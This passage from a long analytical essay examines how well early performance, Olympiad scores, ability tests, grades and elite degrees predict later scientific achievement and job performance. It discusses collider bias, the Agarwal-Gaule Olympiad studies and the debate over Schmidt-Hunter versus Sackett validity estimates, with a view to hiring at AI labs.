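The second conclusion is that the very top performers tended to do less well early on than those just below them. Güllich and colleagues compare 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 scientists who were nominated but never won. The future laureates had lower citation rankings than the other nominees 28 years before the award or nomination, but had overtaken them by the end of that period. A German study compared 45 Nobel laureates with 307 winners of the country's highest science award. The laureates had less often held scholarships as students and had taken longer to become full professors.

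The pattern is similar in sport and chess. World-class athletes had done worse in their early years than athletes who only reached national class. Chess players who reached the world's top three had peak ratings 48 points higher than those who ranked fourth to tenth, but at age 14 their ratings had been 62 points lower. With a 62-point gap, the stronger player should score about 59% in games between the two (own calculation), so the difference at age 14 was not large.

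Among scientists, the laureates made slower early progress than the national prizewinners, by 0.41 standard deviations. If early progress is normally distributed in both groups, a randomly chosen laureate would have started more slowly than a randomly chosen national prizewinner about 61% of the time (own calculation). The laureates had also studied or worked in more fields, by 0.58 standard deviations.

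Güllich and colleagues suggest three reasons why breadth might help. People who try several fields are more likely to find one that suits them. They may also become better at learning, because they have had to learn in different ways. And they run less risk of burning out or getting stuck in a field they no longer enjoy. All three explanations are plausible, but none has been tested against the alternatives in these data.

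The comparisons themselves have problems. The Nobel data begin when most of the people in them were already working scientists, so they don't measure performance at school or on entrance tests. The graph counts years back from the award or nomination, so a laureate and a nominee at the same point on it could be at different stages of their careers. Güllich and colleagues could not check each person's career stage because they took the Nobel curves from a published graph of averages.

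The chess sample mixes generations. Viswanathan Anand, whom Güllich and colleagues name as a player without an exceptional youth, turned 14 in 1983. Gukesh Dommaraju, their example of a prodigy, turned 14 in 2020, after a childhood with strong chess computers and online opponents. Comparing the two players' ratings at 14 partly compares their eras. One group has 15 players and the other has nine, so a few such cases could change the result.

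### How the sample could create the pattern

Critics raised a more basic objection within days. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asked whether the study was conditioning on a collider, and remarked that short players do pretty well in the NBA. Height helps in basketball, but a short player gets in only if he is extraordinarily good at the rest of the game.

The behavioural geneticist Michel Nivard made the same argument in detail. In a passage quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), he writes that early and adult performance are positively related in the population but negatively related when the sample is restricted to the elite. On this view, the negative slope "is the mechanical consequence of selection".

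The computer scientist Alex Dimakis, quoted on bubbles.town, says the paper makes this mistake and also commits the base-rate fallacy. The second criticism is only partly fair, because Güllich and colleagues explain the base rates and give the odds ratio of 49, as Dimakis acknowledges. Their mistake is in the advice they give to selectors.

The objection about collider bias is stronger, but it depends on how people got into the sample. Selecting them on adult performance alone weakens a positive correlation without reversing it. The correlation turns negative only if early performance also helps people get into the sample, as a reader's comment at The Common Reader explains.

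If early and adult performance correlate at 0.6 in the whole population, the correlation among the top 1% depends heavily on how someone gets into that group.

| How the top 1% is chosen | Correlation within it |
|---|---|
| Adult performance only | 0.23 |
| Adult performance, with early performance given a quarter of its weight | −0.19 |
| Both, weighted equally | −0.44 |

(Own calculations, assuming bell curves.)

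The correlation reaches zero when early performance counts a little over a tenth as much as adult performance, so a small early advantage in getting noticed would be enough to produce this result.

In science, such an advantage might come from the nomination process. People nominate scientists they have heard of, so a researcher with a famous early paper may be nominated for later work that would not have earned a stranger a nomination. In sport, good junior results bring squad places and funding, which keep people in the sport long enough to reach national class. The argument works less well for chess, where the adult ranking depends only on results. There, the small sample and the mix of generations are the more likely problems.

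Nivard showed that selection could produce the pattern. A later preprint, *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, tests the idea on career records from chess and athletics as well as in simulations. In both, early predictors weakened or reversed among the elite, and the size of the effect depended strongly on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined elite performance. In such samples, a weak positive effect can look the same as a weak negative one.

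Expertise research faced a version of this problem in the early 1990s, when some researchers concluded from studies of experts that cognitive ability plays no role in developing expertise. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* recounts critics' later reply that studying only experts removes most of the variation in ability.

In the main text of their review, Güllich and colleagues argue that neither regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones) nor range restriction could make practice in a single discipline look helpful among juniors and harmful among adult champions. Collider bias could produce this pattern, and the team does not appear to have published a reply to that criticism.

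A slow, broad start may still help, and laureates may benefit from having worked in several fields. But comparing laureates with nominees cannot establish this, and it gives an employer no reason to prefer the candidate with the weaker early record. To find out whether such a start helps, researchers would need to follow everyone who started, including those who never came close to a prize.

### Following gifted children into adulthood

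In the 1920s Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford, began to follow about 1,500 Californian children with high IQs. As a group they did well. *Systematic Literature Review*, which covers the careers of gifted adults, cites Terman's study among those in which gifted people earned more than comparison groups, and suggests that their longer education could explain the difference. But Terman's screening passed over two boys, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who later won Nobel Prizes in physics. A few such misses are to be expected when so many more children fall below the cutoff than above it, so the story doesn't prove that the tests failed, though people often tell it that way.

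The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, is the larger modern successor. According to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, the study's founders planned to follow more than 5,000 talented people in five cohorts for 50 years. Four of the cohorts came from talent searches in which 12- and 13-year-olds took the SAT, a university entrance test designed for pupils about five years older. An ordinary school test would have been too easy to separate very good pupils from exceptional ones. The fifth cohort was made up of graduate students at leading American science and engineering departments, which let the researchers check whether their findings also held for people chosen at a later age.

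The outcomes in these studies look very different from an overlap of 1%. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that gifted students earn doctorates, publish, patent and gain university tenure at two to eight times the rate of the general population. *Sustained Attention in Intellectually Gifted Children Assessed Using a Continuous Performance Test* puts the multiple for doctorates at 50. The two probably describe different groups. The higher figure presumably refers to the most extreme scorers and a base rate of around 1%, because if 2% of the general population had doctorates, everyone in the gifted group would need one to reach a multiple of 50.

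Güllich and colleagues' 99% figure uses data from this same study. The contrast comes partly from the outcome measured, since many people with doctorates never become top earners, and partly from how the overlap is counted. Suppose 2% of people earn doctorates and children in the top 1% on a test do so at eight times that rate. Then 16% of these gifted children earn doctorates, and they make up 8% of all people with doctorates. Yet of all the people who were gifted children or earned doctorates, 94% belong to only one of the two groups (own calculation).

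According to the same review, score differences within the top 1% are still associated with differences in later achievement, which also counts against the idea that scores stop mattering above some threshold. If that is right, an employer choosing among very high scorers can still learn something from their scores, though the narrow range of scores will make the link hard to see.

Doctorates and tenure are partly further credentials, however, and the institutions that award them look at test scores and earlier degrees. Patents and publications are better measures of productivity. The effects of ability are also hard to separate from the effects of what happened after the test. Talent searches can lead to special courses and ambitious friends, and the children learn that somebody thinks they are exceptional. An employer who only wants a forecast can ignore this problem, but it matters to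 anyone who wants to know what the test measured.

Looking back at the records of successful people is easier than following students forward, but it gives less information. In 1960 the British psychologist Liam Hudson examined the degree classes of eminent British scientists and found that many had not taken a first, the highest class. How much this counts against degree class as a predictor of eminence depends on how rare firsts were. In a hypothetical case where 10% of science graduates took firsts and only half of the eminent scientists had one, a graduate with a first would still have been nine times as likely to become eminent as a graduate without one.

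*Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability*, a modern American study, gives a result more favorable to credentials. About half of the large group of American leaders it covers had attended a university or graduate school whose average test scores were in the top 1%. The share ranged from 21% of members of the House of Representatives to 90% of academics who attended the Davos meeting. The analysis treats everyone from those schools as being in the top 1% of ability, and so concludes that such people are over-represented by a factor of about 50. But some students at those schools may have scored below the top 1%, and attending a famous school may itself help people become leaders.

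None of these datasets is about AI researchers, and the time between test and outcome is longer than most employers have to predict. A lab hiring a 25-year-old can look at work from the previous year, which should be a better guide to the next few years than a test at 12 is to a whole career. The large multiples for gifted children compare them with the general population, so they don't apply to a choice between two people with doctorates, who have already come through several rounds of selection.

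## What Olympiad results say about later research

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) lets researchers compare people who have already passed several rounds of selection. Each country sends up to six school students a year, normally the best from its national contests, to attempt six problems worth seven points each. Because the results are public, researchers can follow everyone who competed, including those who never came close to a prize, which was not possible in the Nobel comparisons.

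In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. They used each person's score from the last year they took part, and matched names to databases of mathematics doctorates, papers and citations up to 2015. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11, and about 22% of contestants later earned a doctorate in mathematics.

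### What a point predicts

Each extra Olympiad point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations, after adjusting for differences between countries and years. An 11-point difference, or one standard deviation, would correspond to about a third more publications and 60% more citations (own calculation). Points on the hardest problems were stronger predictors than points on the easier ones.

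Some of this gain arises because high scorers are more likely to become mathematicians. But in an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal and Gaulé (2018) found that among the 1,023 contestants who had completed a mathematics doctorate, each additional point was still associated with about 2% more publications and 4% more citations. Higher scorers also did better than people who had competed in the same year and earned their doctorates at the same university, so the score helped predict later output even after accounting for graduate school.

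Olympiad scores alone explained about 8% of the variation in later publications and citations, a correlation of about 0.28, so they were a weak guide to any one person's research output. Range restriction probably weakens the correlation, because all the contestants are very good at mathematics. The size of this effect is unknown because ordinary pupils never sit the test.

The most quoted result is Agarwal and Gaule's finding that IMO gold medallists with mathematics doctorates were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten leading doctoral programmes. Their sample had 145 gold medallists and about 9,000 graduates. The gold medallists also published more and received more citations, but by much smaller margins.

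The fifty-fold figure depends on only about nine people, the roughly 0.2% of all contestants who became Fields medallists. It also leaves out the majority of gold medallists, who never took a mathematics doctorate. Counting all of the roughly 380 gold medallists would cut the multiple to about 19 (own calculation), which is still very large and is the better figure for a university choosing among 18-year-olds.

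### The medal or the score

A gold medal on a CV might help someone's career regardless of their ability. Researchers can test this by comparing contestants just above and just below a medal cutoff. In 2000, for example, gold required 30 points, so contestants with 29 won silver. Contestants don't know the cutoffs while solving the problems, so those on either side of one should be nearly equal in ability despite holding different medals.

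Agarwal and Gaulé pooled the gold, silver and bronze cutoffs and compared people on either side. A better medal made almost no difference to whether people earned a doctorate, whether they earned one from a top-ten university, or how many publications and citations they had. Yet among gold medallists, those with more points did better on all four measures. The score therefore appears to predict later research, with the medal adding little or nothing.

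The estimates are imprecise, so a small effect of the medal is still possible. Fields Medals are too rare to test in this way. The comparison also can't measure the effect of taking part in the contest, since people on both sides of a cutoff had trained for it and travelled to it. Calaway, who studies mathematics teachers in the United States, finds that teachers who organise clubs and competitions cause their students to win more honours, attend more selective universities and more often study science and engineering. A high score can therefore partly reflect a good teacher.

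### The same score in a poorer country

Contestants from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Scoring 14 fewer points would lower the chance by about as much (own calculation). Agarwal and Gaule also report 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations for contestants from low-income countries, but these figures are coefficients from a logarithmic model read directly as percentages. Converted correctly, the gaps are about 29% and 43% (own calculation).

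Most of the loss of research talent in poorer countries seems to happen before the doctorate. Among contestants who completed one, Agarwal and Gaulé found no clear difference in output between rich and poor countries. Contestants from poorer countries less often took a doctorate at home, and doctorates abroad did not make up the difference. Medallists from low-income countries were no more likely to turn up in other academic fields or in visible jobs in industry.

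Agarwal, writing for the IMF (2025), suggests that students in poorer countries may lack access to top universities, institutional support and international networks. Alternatively, they may use the contest mainly to get into a good university, or may prefer careers that pay sooner. Heavier training could also have inflated their scores, but they were less likely to have competed more than once, which counts against this. Whatever the cause, a test rank predicts research less well for people who have no easy route into research.

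### One gold medallist in 56

In a second study, *Finding Young Einsteins* (2024), Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang looked beyond mathematics. They searched among the participants in five school Olympiads for winners of 126 major scientific prizes, including the Nobel Prizes, the Fields Medal and the Turing Award in computing. Agarwal and Gaule have a stake in the result because they founded a fund that supports Olympiad medallists (IMF, *The Talent Equation*, 2025), but the underlying lists are public, so others can check the counts.

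Olympiad participants won 107 (5%) of the 2,124 prizes awarded between 2010 and 2023. About one in 56 IMO gold medallists had won one of these prizes, compared with about one in 4,100 undergraduate alumni of ten leading universities.

About 50 people win IMO gold each year, and on average roughly one of them later wins a major prize. If 50 typical entrants to the ten leading universities were picked each year instead, they would produce one winner about every 80 years (own calculation). But 55 of every 56 gold medallists win no such prize, and about 95% of the prizes went to people who had never taken part in an Olympiad.

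Olympiad participants and major prizewinners look almost unrelated on the measure that Güllich and colleagues used. Of the 37,244 participants in the study, about 0.3% later won a prize, while 5% of prizewinners had been participants, so more than 99% of people across the two groups belong to only one (own calculation). This is partly due to timing. Many participants are still too young to have won a prize, and most older prizewinners had little chance to enter an Olympiad, since all the Olympiads together had only about 345 contestants in 1985.

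The comparison with universities overstates the medallists' advantage, because it includes alumni who studied subjects such as history or law and so would not have won a science prize. If a third of the alumni had studied science and had won all the prizes, the gold medallists' advantage would fall from more than 70-fold to about 25-fold (own calculation).

The revised *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) reports that Olympiad medallists win 10% of what it calls the world's most prestigious science prizes, and that three in 100 IMO gold medallists win one. These figures are higher than the earlier ones, presumably because the list of prizes changed. If so, the percentages depend a good deal on which prizes count as major.

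### Large differences between subjects

| Olympiad | Prizes won by participants, 2010–2023 | Medallists' prize rate compared with alumni of ten leading universities | Top scorers in 2000 who earned a doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | about 88 | about 30 times | 65% |
| Informatics | 10 | about 10 times | 46% |
| Physics | 9 | 2–3 times | 66% |
| Chemistry | 1 | no clear difference | 66% |
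| Biology | 0 | no clear difference | 48% |

Informatics, the programming Olympiad, ranks second, far behind mathematics. Chemistry and biology medals don't predict prizes in these data, but the zeros are weak evidence of no link because major prizes are so rare. Within the margins of error, medallists in either subject could win them at up to about three times the rate of the universities' alumni (own calculation). The biology Olympiad also began only in 1990, so even its first contestants were only about 50 when the count ended.

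Agarwal and colleagues offer several possible reasons why mathematics leads. Its problems may test a more general ability, or the contest may attract more entrants because it needs only pen and paper. Research in other fields may also depend more on equipment and luck. The researchers doubt this last explanation because IMO participants also won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than informatics or physics participants won in any field.

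Those 11 prizes look less impressive as a share. IMO participants won 12.6% of the mathematics prizes but only about 0.7% of the others (own calculation). Much of that gap must reflect the careers they chose, since mathematicians rarely win chemistry prizes. But it still means that most of the evidence for the IMO's predictive power comes from mathematics.

### What a prize rewards

The Fields Medal goes only to mathematicians under 40, which Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge may favour people who showed early promise. Someone who discovers mathematics at 25 has 15 years to earn the medal, while an Olympiad contestant may have been doing serious mathematics since the age of 12. Former IMO medallists won 14 of the 26 Fields Medals awarded between 1994 and 2018. They won two of the four in 2026, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields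 Medalists* (2026). One was Jacob Tsimerman, the recruit to OpenAI, who had a perfect score in 2004. The other two 2026 winners, John Pardon and Hong Wang, were not former contestants, so competing in the IMO is not a requirement for winning the medal.

Prizes also measure recognition, which depends partly on where people work. Of the IMO medallists who completed mathematics doctorates, 36% did so at one of the ten leading universities, where famous supervisors may help both the research and its reputation. This can't fully explain the link between IMO scores and Fields Medals, because the link was about as strong among people from the same graduate school.

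### What mathematicians think of contests

Many leading mathematicians warn against confusing contests with research. IMO contestants get four and a half hours to solve three already-solved problems without books or help. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, told contestants at the 2001 IMO that moving from competitions to research was like moving from a sprint to a marathon. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, compared contests to spelling bees, because good spelling has some connection with good writing but a champion speller may have no talent for writing. Timothy Gowers, who won an IMO gold medal and a Fields Medal, has written that the deepest contributions often come from slow thinkers rather than fast ones.

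Terence Tao, who won IMO gold at 13 and later a Fields Medal, thinks Olympiad training may help someone finish individual steps of a research problem quickly. Most of the work is slower, though, and consists of reading the literature, trying special cases and looking for counterexamples.

These opinions are compatible with the data. Wiles and Thurston describe what research requires, and a contest can predict success in research without closely resembling it, perhaps because contestants who spend years on hard problems for fun tend to enjoy research too. A correlation of 0.28 is also low enough that many people who think slowly could still do well in research. The results are stronger for the hardest problems, which gives the critics some support if those problems reward persistence more than speed. Agarwal and Gaule say that nobody needs to do well in contests to become a successful mathematician.

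### Informatics medallists and AI research

Mathematics is probably the field where contest results have the best chance of predicting later research. Machine-learning research involves running experiments, handling messy data and working in teams, none of which the IMO tests. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is somewhat closer to this work because its contestants write programs. Lee (2024) analysed IOI results from 2011 to 2023 and found them consistent, though subject to random noise, but did not track the contestants' later careers.

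No published study appears to have measured whether informatics medallists do better AI research than their colleagues. The prize data are a poor substitute because fewer than half of the top informatics scorers earned doctorates, and a programmer who does excellent work inside a company is unlikely to win a scientific prize for it.

Many anecdotes show that medallists can do important work in AI. Alex Wei, who led the OpenAI project whose model reached gold-medal standard at the IMO, has an IOI gold medal, as the blogger xquant notes in part four of *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up*. But such cases don't show how many medallists tried to do important work and failed, or how many people without medals did equally well. Larger tallies record medallists' jobs, not their output. For example, 听雨 (2026), in *IMO/IOI奖牌得主18000人追踪*, a Chinese report on the careers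 of 18,000 medallists in mathematics, informatics and physics, reports that 36% of those traced are in academia.

The older results may also apply less well to today's medallists. xquant, in part three of the same series, estimates that the share of IMO gold medallists taking doctorates has been falling by about 1 percent a year for 15 years, and suggests that jobs in technology and finance are drawing them away. Nearly half of gold medallists now study at MIT as undergraduates, up from none 30 years ago. Because medallists now often have an elite degree too, employers will find it harder to tell which credential predicts performance.

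Researchers could test the link between Olympiad results and later AI research directly by matching public IOI results to author names on machine-learning papers, as Agarwal and Gaule did for mathematics. This would miss work that labs keep secret, which may include much of what medallists do there.

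## Degrees, grades and tests as predictors of job performance

Employers routinely rely on measures whose correlation with job performance is about 0.28, the figure for Olympiad scores and later publications, even though that may sound too weak to be useful. Psychologists who study hiring have worked out how useful such measures are.

### What a validity of 0.3 buys an employer

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing staff. They use a simple formula for the value of a selection method compared with hiring at random:

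gain per recruit per year = r × SD × z

Here r is the method's predictive validity, SD is the standard deviation of output among applicants, and z is how far the recruits' average score lies above the applicants' average, in standard deviations. In the studies Schmidt and Hunter cite, the standard deviation of output was 19% of the average in unskilled jobs, 32% in skilled jobs and 48% in managerial and professional jobs.

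Suppose a company has 1,000 applicants for 100 engineering posts and hires the top 100 on a test with a validity of 0.3. The top tenth score on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain in output is 0.3 × 1.75 × 48%, or about 25%. The 100 recruits do as much work as 125 applicants picked at random. About 71 of them are better than the average applicant, compared with 50 under random hiring (own calculation).

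Schmidt and Hunter also estimated that the standard deviation of the dollar value of employees' output is at least 40% of salary. At a salary of $150,000, the test would be worth at least $31,500 per recruit per year, or about $3 million per year for all 100.

The gain depends heavily on how choosy the employer can be. If the company had to hire half its applicants, the same test would raise output by only about 11%, and if it had to hire everyone, the test would add nothing. The formula also assumes that everyone who gets an offer accepts it. The best candidates have other offers, so the real gain is probably smaller.

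### How 0.28 became 0.51

Schmidt and Hunter estimated a validity of 0.51 for tests of general mental ability, which measure reasoning with words, numbers and shapes. Work samples had a slightly higher validity of 0.54, but ability tests are cheap and can be used with people who have never done the job, so Schmidt and Hunter treated them as the main measure for hiring. The 0.51 figure came from studies of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs and applies to jobs of medium complexity. The estimate was 0.23 for unskilled jobs and 0.56 for complex technical jobs.

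The correlation that the researchers had actually observed in the medium-complexity jobs was 0.28. Two corrections raised it to 0.51.

The first correction deals with unreliable performance ratings. Most of these studies relied on supervisors' ratings, and two supervisors' ratings of the same worker typically correlate at only 0.5 to 0.6. This disagreement makes the link between scores and performance look weaker than it is, so researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the correlation between raters. If the raters' correlation is 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.28 becomes 0.36. The correction accounts for random disagreement but not for prejudice that supervisors share, as when everyone in a company overrates workers with Stanford degrees.

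The second correction, for range restriction, raised the estimate by another 42%, from 0.36 to 0.51. Most of the later dispute is about this step.

### The case for lower estimates

In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers, themselves included, had been overcorrecting validity estimates for decades. Their argument starts from the difference between predictive studies, in which researchers test applicants and measure their performance later, and concurrent studies, in which they test people who already have the job. About 80% of the studies in this literature are concurrent.

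A large correction may be right when the employer hired on the test itself. But in a concurrent study, the employer hired its staff in some other way, perhaps by interview, before they took the test. Hiring by interview narrows the range of their test scores only to the extent that interview ratings and test scores are correlated. Sackett and colleagues looked for correlations between different selection methods and found none much above 0.5.

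If a company hired the top tenth of candidates using an interview that correlates at 0.5 with an ability test, the test scores of those hired would still be 89% as spread out as the applicants' scores (own calculation). The correction behind the 0.51 figure implied only 67%. A spread that narrow would require the original hiring method to correlate with the test at 0.8 or more, which Sackett and colleagues considered implausible. Researchers had taken large corrections from the few predictive studies that reported the necessary data and applied them to all the others.

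Sackett and colleagues preferred not to correct for range restriction when they had no trustworthy estimate of it. For ability tests, they also included jobs of every complexity and added later American and European studies. Their new estimate of the correlation with job performance was 0.31, down from 0.51. About three-quarters of the drop comes from removing the correction and the rest from the change of data (own calculation).

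| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Range covering 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |
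| Years of education | 0.10 | no new estimate | – |

(Most upper ends of the ranges are own calculations from the reported standard deviations.)

Structured interviews, in which the employer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale, now rank first among the predictors. If the company with 1,000 applicants could interview all of them, replacing an ability test at 0.31 with a structured interview at 0.42 would raise the gain from 26% to 35% (own calculation).

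Structured interviews vary widely around their average validity of 0.42. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recommend reading that figure as "plus or minus .24". A badly designed structured interview could easily predict job performance less well than an ordinary ability test.

The figures in the table fell for different reasons. The old estimate for work samples never included a correction for range restriction, so there was nothing to remove. It fell because a newer meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) covered 54 studies and found a weaker link. Structured interviews also rank first partly because of newer data, as the older studies alone would have given them 0.37.

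Years of education had a validity of only 0.10 in the old table, and Sackett and colleagues found too little information to revise that figure. People in the same job tend to have similar amounts of schooling, which would hide part of any link between schooling and performance. The figure is also weak evidence about elite degrees, since four years at Stanford and four years at an unknown college count the same. Neither ranking includes university prestige.

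### The replies

The American employment service recorded the spread of scores in each of its samples, and scores varied much less among workers in a single job than across the whole workforce. Defenders of the older figure therefore say that the narrow spread was measured, and that Sackett and colleagues set aside real data because it conflicted with their theory. They also point out that concurrent and predictive studies of ability tests tend to find similar correlations, which would be odd if only the predictive studies suffered from serious range restriction.

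The weak point in this defence is the comparison with the whole workforce. Few people who struggle with arithmetic apply to be accountants, so applicants for a job are more alike than workers in general. In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) identify using national norms instead of recent local applicant pools as one reason validities are overestimated. It is unclear how much this matters. An earlier study that Sackett co-wrote found that applicants for a given job varied only about 10% less than the workforce. Reducing the old correction by that amount, instead of dropping it, would give an estimate of about 0.46 for medium-complexity jobs (own calculation).

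In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) disputed the advice not to correct concurrent studies for range restriction, and identified conditions under which it matters in them too. Sackett's team replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that correction is fine when researchers have the information they need, but that most of the original studies don't report how the employees were hired. The team accepts that range restriction can be serious if the old and new hiring methods correlate above 0.7 and the employer hired a tenth of its applicants or fewer, but doubts that the average study meets those conditions. A frontier lab could easily meet them if it hires one applicant in 100 on coding tests and then tries out a new coding test on its engineers. Such a lab should expect its own data to understate the new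 test's value.

The two sides are also partly answering different questions. The older, larger estimates come closer to comparing people across the whole population, so they are better suited to finding out whether ability matters for performance in general. An employer needs to know how well a test separates the people who actually apply. If weaker candidates have already decided not to apply, the employer doesn't need the test to screen them out. A well-known lab's applicants are probably a highly selected group, so the lower figures are the better guide for it.

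Newer data lower the estimate further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and finds a correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. Working from an earlier version of this analysis, Sackett and colleagues suggest that the correlation fell because manufacturing has shrunk and employers now count teamwork as part of performance, which ability tests predict less well. Defenders of the tests reply that modern jobs demand more reasoning, so the correlation should have risen. They also suspect that recent studies are unrepresentative, because once the field agreed that the tests worked, researchers had less reason to publish another confirmation and more reason to publish an exception or promote a rival method. Both explanations for the low figure are plausible.

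Researchers still disagree. In *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, Kulikowski calls the downgrading premature and says it rests on too many subjective decisions. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes argue that a lower validity leads to several paradoxes. In *A critical review of the use of cognitive ability testing*, Woods and Patterson (2024), by contrast, want employers filling graduate and professional jobs to give ability tests less weight immediately and eventually replace them. In *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) defend the tests' continued use in both hiring and admissions.

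For technical work, the gap between the two rankings may be smaller than the table suggests. Schmidt and Hunter's figure for complex technical jobs was 0.56. If the same correction raised that figure by 42%, the uncorrected value is about 0.39 (own calculation), close to the new estimate for structured interviews. But the studies behind the 0.56 figure are at least 50 years old, and none of them covered people who train neural networks.

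Sackett and colleagues still regard ability tests as the best available predictor where a job needs long and expensive training, although nobody has yet re-examined the corrections in the research behind that view. They also expect ability to predict maximum performance (how well a soldier repairs a radio while an examiner watches) better than typical performance (how well he works over an ordinary year). A timed coding test measures something much closer to maximum performance, but employers mostly pay for typical performance.

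The size of the estimate also affects fairness. In American data, the average gap between white and Black candidates is 0.79 standard deviations on ability tests and 0.23 on structured interviews. An employer that uses six selection methods can hire a more diverse staff by giving the ability test no weight, but the overall validity of its selection then falls, from 0.66 to 0.46 under the old estimates and from 0.61 to 0.56 under the new ones.

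### Grades, and how quickly they stop mattering

The main evidence on how well grades predict job performance is a 1996 meta-analysis by Roth, BeVier and colleagues, *Meta-analyzing the relationship between grades and job performance*. The observed correlation was 0.16, which rose to between 0.3 and 0.4 after corrections for unreliable ratings, range restriction and other problems.

Correcting 0.16 only for unreliable ratings, using the method Sackett and colleagues prefer, gives about 0.21 (own calculation). The rest of the increase must come mostly from the correction for range restriction, which is now disputed. Employers often hire on grades, so some correction for range restriction is justified, and the true figure probably lies between 0.2 and the 0.30s.

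Time since graduation was one of the two strongest influences on how well grades predicted job performance. Grades predicted it best soon after graduation and much less well several years later. One explanation is that people learn on the job what their courses did not teach, so early differences in knowledge even out. Another is that people who do badly leave or change jobs and no longer appear in the data. It is less likely that ability stops mattering, because in data on about 10,000 American military personnel in 31 occupations, an ability test predicted job performance about equally well among people with different amounts of experience.

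A transcript can therefore tell a lab something about a new graduate, but little about an engineer who has worked for five years.

### What attending an elite college does

The table at the start of this dispute does not include elite degrees, and a simple correlation would not show whether the university itself adds anything, which is the question Ana and Ben raised. Economists have since found groups of real people in Ben's position.

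Dale and Krueger (2002), in *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College*, compared students who had applied to and been accepted by similar sets of colleges but attended different ones. This comparison helps separate the effect of the college from the qualities that got students admitted. Among students who started college in 1976, those who went to more selective colleges later earned about the same as those who did not, except that students from poor families earned more. In a later study using tax-based earnings records, Dale and Krueger again found an average effect close to zero, with gains for Black and Hispanic students and those whose parents had little education.

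Whether this design works depends on why students turn down the more selective college. They may have a scholarship elsewhere, a sick parent or a very clear plan, and such a plan might raise earnings by itself.

In *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023) studied students on the waiting lists of twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges: the eight in the Ivy League plus Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago. Admission from a waiting list depends partly on chance, such as how many places are left and which gaps the college wants to fill. They used this variation to compare similar students who did and did not get in.

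Attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average leading public university had a small effect on average earnings, in line with Dale and Krueger's findings. But it raised the chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by at least half, nearly doubled the chance of attending an elite graduate school and roughly tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm.

The last result matters most for interpreting a lab's staff list. The waitlisted students were about equally able, yet those who got in were far more likely to work for a prestigious employer. Such employers must therefore have so many elite graduates partly because elite colleges help students get jobs there, through recruiters, contacts or the college's name. The study measured only where people worked and what they earned, so it doesn't show that the students who got in became better at the work.

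Chetty and colleagues also found that SAT and ACT scores predicted success after college well, while the factors that gave rich applicants an advantage in admissions, such as having a parent who attended the same college, did not. An elite degree reflects both, so an employer that could see the test score would learn less from the college's name.

### Google and the interview companies

Evidence from technology firms is more relevant to AI labs but much weaker. The best-known example is a 2013 *New York Times* interview in which Laszlo Bock, then Google's head of personnel, said that grades and test scores were worthless for hiring, apart from a slight correlation for new graduates. Bock said that after two or three years, performance at Google was unrelated to performance at university. He also called brainteasers, such as how many golf balls fit in an aeroplane, a complete waste of time.

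Google had a lot of data, but it did not publish the analysis, so outsiders cannot check it. Google had also used grades in hiring, so range restriction and collider bias could have hidden a real link between grades and performance among its staff. Bock's remark that grades stop mattering after a few years is consistent with the meta-analysis. His stronger claim, that grades are worthless, does not follow from data on people Google had already hired.

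In his later book, *Work Rules!*, Bock recommends work samples, ability tests and structured interviews, which he says explain 29%, 26% and 26% of differences in performance. These figures are the squares of Schmidt and Hunter's validities. Squaring the revised validities gives 11%, 10% and 18%. A company that followed Google's advice in 2015 was therefore relying on academic estimates that are now disputed, not on independent evidence from Google.

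In 2018, interviewing.io, which sells practice interviews with experienced engineers, reported that across about a thousand of these interviews, students from elite universities did no better than students from other universities. The company helps people without famous degrees find jobs, so it would benefit if employers stopped filtering by university. The students had also chosen to practise, and those at elite universities who felt they needed practice may not have been typical. The most important limitation is that the results are interview scores, not measures of job performance, so they show at most that university names are a poor guide to who passes technical interviews.

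### When candidates can use AI

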